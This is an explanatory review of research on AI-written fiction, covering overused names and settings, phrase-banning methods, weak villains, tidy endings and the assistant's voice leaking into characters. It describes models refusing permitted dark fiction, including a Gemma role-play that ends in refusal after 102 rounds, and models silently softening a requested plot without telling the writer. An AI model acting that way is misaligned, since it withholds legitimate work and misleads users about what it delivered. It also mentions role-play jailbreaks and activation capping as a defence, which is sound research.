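Tülu 3 used "rather than" less often after DPO, its preference-training stage, which counts against the simple theory that preference training reliably turns small preferences into strong habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter version write papers from real titles and abstracts after each training stage. For papers from 2026, it used the phrase 0.44 times per thousand words after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 after RLVR. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used it about two times per thousand words. The Tülu comparison covers fewer than a hundred papers per stage, but it follows one overused phrase through the training of one model. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the overuse comes from the preference data and objectives of commercial models, which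 outsiders can't inspect.

Their argument about pairwise ratings applies more directly to fiction. A rater who compares two answers sees each phrase once or twice and can't tell how tiresome it becomes over hundreds of texts. A rater who compares two stories likewise sees one lighthouse setting and has no reason to mark it down, as someone who had read fifty of them would. This would explain why preference training fails to remove a habit, but not why the model has it.

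*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of post-training as a whole by comparing base and assistant models from the same families. The models continued the same human-written openings in five genres, including fiction. In every genre, the assistants' text had less word-for-word overlap with a large body of human writing than the base models' text did. Across the genres, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'. Anand and colleagues say they can't tell whether the instruction data, preference training, safety policies or chat format caused the difference.

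### Elias in the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), the source of the "Elias" counts above, is the most detailed attempt to trace overused words in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model for 5,000 stories each, using five variants of the prompt "Write a story" that specified no subject or style. They used another model to extract the names, places and professions, and identified 11 core words that kept recurring.

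At least one of the 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1, "Elias" in 26.5, "Mara" in 16.7 and "Elara" in 13.1. The other six were "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor". More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

All four models overused lighthouses, but their choice of names differed more than Hamilton and Mimno suggest when they report little difference between the models. Gemini wrote "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude only 9 times. GPT preferred "Mara" and OLMo "Elara". The ratio of 900 for "Elias" is an average across models that differ widely, with ratios of about 4,000 for Gemini and about 3 for Claude.

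Because OLMo 3's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the words there. These are rates per million words:

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

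The words are about as rare in the pretraining fiction as in novels, so the pretraining data can't explain the overuse. The names are much more common in the post-training fiction, but still far rarer than in the generated stories. Only about 3,000 of the 79,000 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. Many of the rest are fan fiction about games, cartoons and Japanese media, and some are crude or sexual.

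One or more of the words appear in 3.0 percent of the SFT stories, 8.0 percent of the DPO stories and 10.9 percent of the reinforcement learning stories. This points towards the later stages, because a model that reproduced the mix of stories in its SFT data would use the words in about 3 percent of its own. Something must have amplified them, and preference training can make a model almost certain to choose an option that started with only a modest advantage.

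### Why the shares don't prove it

The SFT data contains 2,092 stories with these words, compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data. Nearly all the stories answer requests more specific than "Write a story". A request for a scene about a cartoon character, for example, won't produce a story about Elias. If most of the few SFT stories that answer open-ended requests include lighthouses, a model could produce many lighthouses just by imitating them. Hamilton and Mimno find that the words are concentrated in generic stories, but they don't report what share of the stories answering open-ended requests contain them.

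Another limitation of the DPO figure is that Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use them more. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on stories it writes itself, so a story in the dataset can influence it only indirectly, for example as a reference answer for the grader.

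The later datasets may have higher shares partly because they contain more text by recent assistants that already had the habit. The share is 2.6 percent in the WildChat stories, which come from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 20.4 percent in one collection built to test several instructions at once.

Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain any model without these stories. They also did not generate stories with OLMo's intermediate versions, which would at least have shown when in training lighthouses began to appear.

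Hamilton and Mimno leave the explanation to future work, but they speculate that alignment may teach a model to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, which would make a kindly lighthouse keeper one of the safest subjects left. This is plausible and would explain why such a small group of stories could have so much influence. The highest share of any source, 22.8 percent, is in a collection derived from safety data, but that is only about 23 stories.

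### What happens when the words are banned

Paech and colleagues tried to remove overused phrases, not explain them. When a banned phrase appears during generation, their Antislop sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. A softer setting allows a banned word when no alternative fits. In an essay on tapestries, for instance, the sampler might cut the probability of "tapestry" from 99 percent to about 1 percent, which is still 20 times that of the next candidate, "mural".

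At full strength, the sampler kept every banned phrase out of the writing, with lists of up to 8,000 phrases, and an AI judge scored the writing slightly higher than before. The main drawback is that the model wrote 69 percent more slowly with a list of 1,000 phrases and 96 percent more slowly with 8,000.

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues also trained the bans into the model. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), lowers the first token of a banned phrase, raises several alternatives and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to where it was. They trained Gemma 3 12B this way, and for comparison with ordinary DPO on the same choices:

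| Version | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long-form writing | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO had little effect on quality, except that long-form writing scored lower with the shorter list. AI judges gave both quality scores, though, and no human readers checked them.

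In the DPO runs, every training pair favoured a less hackneyed word, yet with the longer list the model's vocabulary became about a quarter less varied. Preference training can evidently narrow a model's language even when the preferences favour originality. But these runs went well past the point where Paech and colleagues saw quality begin to fall, so developers' normal training may not do the same damage.

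Removing particular words also doesn't stop a model from overusing a few others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested 20 models, including Gemma and a version of it trained with Antislop. When told to avoid its 20 most frequent names, Gemma switched to "Hemlock" and the Antislop version to "Fitzwilliam", which it used 51 times. Overall, such bans still reduced repetition. The chance that two characters drawn from a model's stories shared a name fell from about 7 percent to under 2 percent. But in English, the share of characters with real first names also fell, from 52 to 20 percent.

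Word lists can't detect repeated plot events either. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a Kafka story 100 times from the point where a lost man asks a policeman the way. In 50 of the continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, whereas Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up.

### The experiment that would settle it

Proving the cause would take training runs that differ in only one respect. A researcher could start from OLMo 3's SFT version, count how often lighthouses already appear in its stories, and then run DPO twice, once without the 548 pairs whose preferred story contains a core word and once without 548 other story pairs. If lighthouses became much rarer only in the first case, and repeated runs gave the same result, those pairs would be a cause. A stronger test would change every lighthouse in the preferred stories to a windmill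 and check whether the model starts writing about windmills.

The other explanations could be tested the same way. Leaving out the safety data would test Hamilton and Mimno's conjecture. To test whether raters' taste for these words explains their overuse, researchers could adapt the test of typicality bias by adjusting the ratings to remove the words' effect.

None of these studies ran such an experiment. Juzek and Ward measured raters' preferences but did not train a model on them, and Zamaraeva and colleagues compared finished versions of Tülu 3 without changing its training data. Paech and colleagues trained models only to remove overused patterns the models already had.

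## Are villains, violence and unhappy endings softened, and is alignment the cause?

Hamilton and Mimno guessed that models write about lighthouse keepers because alignment training steers them away from adult subjects. This fits a common complaint that assistants won't write anything dark, but the complaint covers at least three failures. Suppose a writer wants the man in the ticket booth to charm Ines into signing away her late mother's house. The model may refuse to write the scene. It may write the scene but have the man lose his nerve and tear up the contract, without telling the writer it changed the plot. Or it may follow the request but write the scene badly, with the man snarling and banging on the counter, so readers don't believe Ines would sign.

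Refusals are easy to count, and they almost certainly come from post-training, because base models have little tendency to refuse requests. Finding silent softening requires comparing each story with what the writer asked for. Badly written villains are the hardest to explain, since the cause might be safety training or simply the difficulty of writing cunning people.

### What developers allow

The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic leave a lot of room for dark fiction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". The red lines in the *Model Spec* (2025) forbid using OpenAI's models to "facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as acts of violence. They don't rule out a murder in a novel, because it doesn't facilitate a real one.

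The rules on sensitive content matter more for fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised an early 2025 version of them in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI prohibited only sexual content involving minors outright. It restricted dangerous information and sensitive personal data, and it allowed erotica and gore "in appropriate contexts". Models could transform sensitive material that a user supplied, so a novelist could presumably get help editing a gory chapter even if the model wouldn't write one from scratch. Separate rules against hateful content and violent extremism might make it harder to write a novel narrated by a fanatic, but nothing in the summary rules out murderers, liars or unhappy endings.

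Anthropic relies less on fixed rules and more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says Claude's help shouldn't be "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". It also explains how training on one narrow rule can have broad effects. If Anthropic taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. Something similar could happen in fiction without anyone intending it. A model trained never to deceive its users might get worse at writing characters who deceive each other. This is speculative, but it would explain why a model might be unable to write a villain even when its developer permits it.

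Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match their intentions. Users have noticed a similar gap at OpenAI. In late 2025 one of them posted a complaint on OpenAI's community forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, but ChatGPT told the user that it would never allow explicit content again. This is weak evidence, much less useful than tests of what models write, because chatbots are often wrong about their own rules and may lack information about a recent announcement.

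### How well models play villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the largest such test of villains. They took characters from an existing collection of scenes, mostly from well-known novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them into four moral levels. Paragons are virtuous, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use doubtful methods. Egoists put their own interests first, and villains, like Joffrey in *A Game of Thrones*, set out to hurt people. The test used 800 characters, 200 from each level.

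Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to play the part as "an expert actor". An AI judge then looked for places where the character acted out of character, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *M* is the highest single one, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates characters who speak often and so have more chances to slip.

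In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original novel, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, they have a shouting match in which she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". The judge took 5 points from Maeve for giving away a secret too easily and 3 for her open rage. If she spoke six times, she would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of smiles and hints. Its Maeve lost 4 points for one reckless provocation and would score 3.5 if she also spoke six times.

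Across all the models, paragons averaged 3.21, flawed-but-good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The biggest drop, 0.43, is between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, so the models already have trouble with characters who are selfish but not villainous. The pattern was the same whether the prompt used the first or the third person, and letting the models reason before they answered did not help.

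The drop from paragons to villains is consistent but not very large, at 0.59 points in total. One extra inconsistency of the mildest kind lowers a character's score by 0.5 or 0.6 points. Speaking four fewer times would lower it by the same amount through the last term of the formula, though speaking less also leaves fewer chances for mistakes.

The Maeve scene is also an odd example of a model being "too good to be bad", because Claude's characters are more violent than the original ones but lack their cunning. Yi and colleagues report that models often fail this way, replacing manipulation with plain aggression. They suggest that safety training penalizes deceptive language more heavily than generic aggression. That might be true, but the result is still bad writing, and relaxing a developer's rules on violence would not fix it.

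### Is safety training the reason?

Yi and colleagues believe so. Their best evidence is probably Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's models have a reputation for heavy safety training, and this one scored 3.37 on flawed-but-good characters but 2.56 on villains, a drop of 0.81 compared with an average drop of 0.52. General ability doesn't seem to help much with writing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode shared first place on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, but came fourteenth of 18 on villains. GLM-4.6 came tenth on Arena and first on villains.

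Yi and colleagues did not measure how much safety training each model had, and a model's reputation is a poor substitute. Qwen3-Max (2.33) and DeepSeek-V3 (2.41) had the lowest villain scores, lower than any Claude model. Grok 4, known for having fewer restrictions, scored 2.54, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode.

The scores for particular traits don't clearly support the safety explanation either. Yi and colleagues argue that models struggle most with traits that conflict with honesty and helpfulness, such as deceit and selfishness. These are the average penalties for characters with six common traits, where a higher number means a worse performance:

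| Trait | Paragons | Flawed-but-good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Ambitious | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Impulsive | 2.83 | 3.02 | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Selfish | – | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Manipulative | – | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | – | – | 3.46 | 3.33 |

Loyal villains had higher penalties than cruel or manipulative ones, and even loyal paragons did worse than cruel villains. Some of these averages cover only five or six characters. Each character also has several traits, so a loyal villain may do badly because he is deceitful. For the same reason, the penalty for "deceitful" is not evidence that deceit itself was the problem.

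Villains may simply be harder to play. A manipulator has to say one thing and want another while letting the reader see both, whereas a hero in a moral crisis can say what he thinks. This would explain why models also struggle with selfish characters, and why Begbie from *Trainspotting*, who is violent and impulsive, was among the five villains with the lowest penalties. A shortage of villains in the training data is a less convincing explanation. Only 2.6 percent of the characters in the full collection are villains, but models also play egoists badly, and egoists make up 27.5 percent, more than paragons.

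The AI judge adds more uncertainty because it scored how closely a performance matched a list of traits, not how good the villain was. In GLM-4.6's version of the tower scene, Erawan admits to being bored. Many novelists would have kept that line, but the judge took off 4 points for it because a paranoid king wouldn't show weakness.

The test included only chat models, with no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training lowered the villains' scores.

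### Explained themes and settled endings

Yi and colleagues asked for villains explicitly, whereas Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues studied what models write from ordinary story prompts in *StoryScope* (2026). They used a Gemini model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five recent assistants. Another Gemini model answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether its narrator comments on the theme. Its answers agreed well with those of two human annotators on a small sample.

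The assistants refused only 24 of about 51,000 requests, although the original stories included horror and crime. Refusal is a very minor problem for prompts like these. The figure may slightly understate how often the assistants refuse dark material, because Gemini could have left the worst events out of its prompts.

The stories themselves differed much more:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
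|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's own choice brings the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |

Russell and colleagues also found that human authors were more comfortable with ambiguous endings. In an AI version of the ferry story, Ines would probably decide to forgive her brother and watch the sun come up, and the narrator would explain that some debts can only be let go.

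Length may explain some of the gap, because three of the five models wrote only about half as many words as the human authors, which leaves less room for subplots. Length doesn't explain why the narrators state the moral.

A settled ending can still be unhappy, as when a character comes to accept a terrible loss. These models don't avoid gloom, either. Gemini had the tidiest endings of the five, but 88 percent of its stories had settings classed as bleak and oppressive, so a writer who finds them too comforting is probably objecting to how they end. If a writer finds Claude's stories too gentle, the reason may be the middle, since their events escalated less than those in the other models' stories.

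*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also found that most human authors left something about their protagonist unresolved, while most of the models' stories did not. The study compared 200 stories from Reddit with 4,400 that GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral wrote from matching prompts. A Llama model classified each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory, such as complex or simple. The models' protagonists were more likely than the human authors' to fit a stereotype and to change during the story, for example from sad to joyful.

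This only partly matches the common complaint that AI characters are flat. Most protagonists in both groups were classified as complex, and the great majority came across as whole, consistent people. In the models' science fiction and fantasy, 41 percent of protagonists ended with something unresolved. The classifications are rough, since even the human experts who labelled the test stories agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect).

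In July 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 小说洞察* that Brei and colleagues blamed AI's "safety strategy" for stereotyped characters and happy endings. Their paper does not test safety training or measure whether endings are happy. It says that models "play it safe" by tying up loose ends, and IT之家 may have mistranslated that phrase. Some separate evidence on happiness comes from Appel, Malecki and colleagues, who found more positive emotion in ChatGPT's stories than in stories by 100 students.

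### Wars that end in festivals

The clearest cases of softening come from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025). Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, from prompts like "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In nearly every country's stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and puts this right by organising an event. The American stories have trains and harvest festivals, and the Norwegian ones have forest spirits, but there is almost no romance, and the threat is usually something like a property developer or an imbalance with nature.

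The model wrote about war in much the same way. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers hold meetings and paint murals, people around the world protest in support, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home. In the Israeli stories, the war is mostly in the background and the opponents are vague, such as masked people who want to destroy a peace artwork. Friendship or a community project generally wins the neighbours over.

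But another Palestinian story leaves its conflict unresolved. Soldiers with batons attack a group of young men, the village responds with marches and a festival, and the soldiers come back with their rifles raised. The heroine knows that the struggle will go on. So the model can write such an ending without being asked, though it rarely does.

These prompts show only what the model writes by default. Rettberg and Wigers chose a minimal prompt for that reason, and they say it's not how to get good stories out of a model. They also wonder whether the prompt caused some of the sameness. Asking for a "Norwegian story" encourages a story about Norwegian heritage, and a writer who asked for a story about a massacre might get something different.

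### What would also be true of a base model

StoryScope, CASPER and the country stories include no base models, so they can't show that alignment training causes assistants to explain and resolve too much.

Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the blandness of the war stories comes from censorship or from the model itself, and answer that it is probably both. They mention that OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid violence or removed violent pages from its pretraining data, and that the model may also have picked up a plot that was already very common. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American channel known for cosy romances, found that the heroine returns to her home town in 40 percent of them. Of the three possible causes, only training the model to avoid violence is alignment training, since the other two would also shape the base model.

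Rettberg and Wigers cite, as evidence of training against violence, that OpenAI's models do well on tests of whether they refuse requests about extremism, hate and self-harm, which are also common subjects for novels. But these results come from OpenAI's report on its o-series reasoning models, which don't include GPT-4o mini.

The most direct evidence about cause is Li and colleagues' experiment with Olmo, in which post-training removed most of the quarrels from the stories but not the grief. That would fit with endings in which characters quietly accept things. But most of the fall in conflict came at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when the prompt also changed, so it's hard to attribute the fall to preference training, or to safety data in particular.

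West and Potts's poems offer weaker evidence. The base model won none of the four contests for pleasantness, but if all three models wrote equally pleasant poems, any given one would still win none by chance about one time in five.

Neither experiment included a villain who had to deceive someone. To find out whether alignment makes villains worse, researchers could run Yi and colleagues' 800 characters through Olmo's base model and each later version, presenting each scene as the opening of a playscript. If the base model's villains also scored about 0.6 below its paragons, alignment training would not be the explanation. If the gap first appeared after SFT, researchers could then repeat SFT without the safety data. Testing models with their refusals removed would be easier, but it would be only a partial check, because a model that no longer refuses may still write clumsy villains.

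### When softening is reasonable

Someone who types "write a story" hasn't asked for cruelty, and a company with a billion users can't assume that they all want it. Many will be children, or adults who would like something pleasant before bed. Gentle stories have an audience, including the people who watch Hallmark films. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about form in *CraftAlign*. They note that an explicit theme and a fully closed ending may suit a children's fable, but they feel formulaic in psychological suspense.

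This is a good defence of a gentle default, but not of a model that stays gentle when a user asks for suspense. It also doesn't apply to Yi and colleagues' test, where the prompt named a villain and described his character.

Some limits should hold even when the user objects. Few people would want OpenAI to drop its ban on sexual content involving minors for the sake of literature. Limits on dangerous information also do little harm to fiction. In a novel about a poisoner, a model can make the poison believable and the murder frightening without giving the dose or a recipe that works.

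Softening a story without telling the writer is much harder to justify than openly refusing to write a scene. If a model refuses to have the man in the ticket booth cheat Ines out of her house, the writer knows and can rephrase the request, use another model or write the scene themselves. If the model has him tear up the contract instead, the writer may not notice until several chapters later, when the plot depends on Ines having lost the house.

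## Do fictional characters end up talking like the assistant?

A common complaint about dialogue written by assistants is that everyone in the story has the same good manners. Characters describe their feelings in complete sentences, validate each other's, hedge, apologise and come round to agreeing, whether they are dockers, duchesses or eleven years old. Here is an invented exchange in that manner, set at a ferry port in 1911:

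> "You told me the last ferry left at nine," said Ines. "My mother's funeral is tomorrow." The man put down his coins. "I'm so sorry. That must be incredibly painful, and you have every right to be angry with me. I think I was afraid of disappointing you." Ines let out a breath. "Thank you for saying that. Perhaps we were both doing our best."

And here is the same quarrel without it:

> "You said nine." "Nine in summer." He went on counting. "It's my mother's funeral." "Then she'll wait."

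A character can talk like the assistant even when the plot hasn't been softened. The man could cheat Ines out of her house in either version, but in the first he would probably still sound like the assistant, for example by thanking her for her openness.

### The assistant as the default speaker

The usual explanation starts from the fact that a base model has no voice of its own and continues a text in the voice of whoever is speaking in it. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus called such a model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, retells an example in which a user got a dumb answer to a question, then got a smart one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The model was completing a text both times, and the second text had a cleverer speaker. After the training that produced ChatGPT, Alexander writes, the model "only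 ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (helpful, harmless and honest).

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, adds that this character is badly underwritten. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the argument, developers never defined the assistant coherently, so the model fills the gap with patterns from pretraining and from post-training examples that don't agree with each other. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* suggests that the model had to work out what kind of person is always cheerful and never embarrasses a company, and arrived at someone who uses a "customer service voice" all the time.

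In Anthropic's version of the idea, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *LLMs roleplay characters* takes this to mean that the model learns to treat all its text as the Assistant's. If that is right, the Assistant is playing every character in a story, including the villains and children. But the Assistant may be only the default, in which case the model can still simulate other characters if the writer's prompt is strong enough to move it away from the Assistant.

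### What researchers measured inside the models

A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns in these numbers that control character traits. As Lambert explains, researchers average the activations over answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average over answers that don't, which gives the persona vector. They can then strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, or weaken it by subtracting one.

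Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared how language models represent different characters. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, using five instructions for each role and 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from roles like the bard, the ghost and the trickster to roles like the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end. On the other main directions, it was well inside the range.

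In Llama, the traits closest to the Assistant included patient, diplomatic and supportive, and the most distant included petty, sarcastic and flippant. So a model playing a petty, sarcastic ticket clerk has to move far from its default, and if it moves only part of the way, the clerk might be rude and then supportive. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues recorded single characters answering questions, not several characters talking in a story. Someone could test it by measuring where each character's lines fall on the axis.

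The researchers also pushed the models' activations along the axis. When Qwen was moved away from the Assistant and told to be an economist, it stopped introducing itself as a language model and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. This wouldn't fix flat dialogue, because characters who all spoke that way would sound just as uniform.

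The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the Assistant's end of it, the models more often completed "My job is to" the way a therapist or consultant would, and described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. The soothing voice therefore comes from people in the pretraining text, and post-training makes it the default.

The Assistant persona is a fairly loose default. How close a model stayed to it depended much more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as one to make a piece "rougher, more ironic", moved models away from the Assistant, while ordinary conversations about writing help mostly did not.

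Developers may have reasons to keep models closer to the Assistant. Models further from it were more likely to answer harmful questions, and Lu and colleagues cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent by preventing activations from moving too far from the Assistant along the axis. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. None of the tests covers fiction, and a limit that stops a model from taking on a harmful persona, such as a demon, could easily also make it worse at playing a trickster.

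### How different do the characters sound?

Human authors' characters sound somewhat alike too. *From stage to page* (Šeļa, Nagy and colleagues, 2023), which measured the speech of 3,301 characters in 2,324 plays, cites earlier findings that characters' styles differ detectably but stay within their author's range. A fair comparison would test whether an assistant's range is narrower than a playwright's, but nobody seems to have done this directly.

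*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) studied a closely related question using 4,374 short stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the imagined author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexuality. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated the same subjects and names, such as Amara, regardless of the imagined author. The two older models did so less. All three had some alignment training, and the newest also had extra training for chat, so the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the repetition.

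The best recent numbers come from a study of customer service conversations, *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026). Current models played eight types of customer, including an anxious inquirer, a frustrated complainer and a rambling storyteller. The study measured how often two conversations by the same customer were more alike, in spelling and small words, than two by different customers. A score of 0.5 means the voices are indistinguishable, and 1 means the same customer's conversations are always more alike. Some prompts described the customer's personality and gave example phrases. Others specified speech habits, such as how often the customer hedges or uses capitals, and added rules against behaving like an assistant.

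| Model | Personality described | Speech habits specified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Given only a description, every model wrote voices that were close to indistinguishable. The scores below 0.5 are probably an artefact. Different customers often reported the same problem, but no customer reported the same problem twice, so shared subject matter made different customers look more alike. The true separation may be a little better than the table shows.

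The rules against assistant behaviour mattered a lot. When Konnelly and colleagues removed them and kept the speech habits, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 0.65 to 0.52. This is good evidence that the assistant's manner makes it harder to write in other voices, at least for that model. As they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that alignment training caused the problem, because every model they tested was an assistant. They had planned to include a model trained to write users' turns, but it was too unstable.

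### Drift over a long conversation

Even when a model plays a character well at first, it tends to go back to sounding like the assistant as the conversation continues. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, for more than 100 rounds. An AI judge found that the characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined. The answers also grew more like those the same model gave without a character, and by the end 41 percent fewer word patterns distinguished the two.

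In one case, Gemma 3 27B played Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series. When asked at the start how to stage a massacre for a TV show, she dwelt on the silence and "the lingering smell of blood". After 102 rounds, the model refused to help, "even for a fictional TV show".

The decline was smaller in larger models, and smaller when the questions were about the character's life than when they were ordinary requests for recipes and travel plans. Writing fiction is more like answering questions about the character's life, so these results may overstate the problem for a novelist. But a model that writes both sides of a dialogue has no human partner to bring it back into character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

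*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) shows that a model can stop speaking as a character when the character's description isn't repeated. A Claude Opus 4.5 agent named Paul began to refer to Paul as someone else. In a reconstruction of this incident, none of 20 sessions failed when the software supplied Paul's description at every turn. When it supplied the description only once and then sent automated check-ins, 37 of 40 failed, although the model could still read the earlier conversation. Some of these agents went back to chatting normally, but when asked who was speaking, nearly all said Claude. The software's standing instructions remained in place throughout, so the model wasn't choosing freely between Paul and its trained default.

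### Scenes from novels

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 conversations from a collection covering 17,966 characters in 771 well-known books. In each scene, a model played every character in turn, and an AI judge deducted points for flaws, using the author's dialogue as a reference. The researchers also trained two Llama 3.1 assistants on dialogue from the books. The larger one's score for human-likeness rose from 46 to 53 out of 100 and its score for fidelity to the characters rose from 44 to 49, while its score for plot quality barely changed. A different Llama model, trained on role-play written by other models, did slightly worse overall than the ordinary assistant.

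Human raters also liked the book-trained models. On a ten-point scale, they gave the small Llama assistant 3.6 and its book-trained version 4.6. The large book-trained model scored 6.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2 and GPT-4o 5.0. Only one person rated each scene, and the models are all older, but the order is clear enough. An assistant can learn to play other people while keeping its assistant training.

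The examples also show that models can turn a character into a caricature instead of giving it the assistant's voice. In a scene from *A Game of Thrones*, the author has Cersei Lannister suppress her anger, but GPT-4o and Claude made her arrogant and proud, much as the villains in Yi and colleagues' test resorted to shouting.

*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested actions as well as speech. Models had to pick a character's real next action from four options, three of them plausible but out of character. In one case, a reformed miser, evidently Scrooge, pretends to be stern with a clerk who arrives late. The Qwen 2.5 assistant missed his change of heart and had him punish the clerk. The small CoSER model was right only 57 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the Llama assistant it came from, so learning to sound like people in books evidently doesn't teach a model what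 they would do.

### Other explanations

Models may struggle to keep several voices apart in one text, and this may well make matters worse. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models had only one character to play and still drifted.

Characters may also drift because a model can give less weight to an instruction as more text follows it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies that support this explanation. Short context doesn't explain the drift, because even the longest of those dialogues, at 110,000 tokens, fitted comfortably within the models' limits, and the characters' descriptions never dropped out. Fading attention is compatible with the theory of the default speaker. If it makes a model stop playing Lestat, post-training would explain why the model becomes a polite assistant rather than another character.

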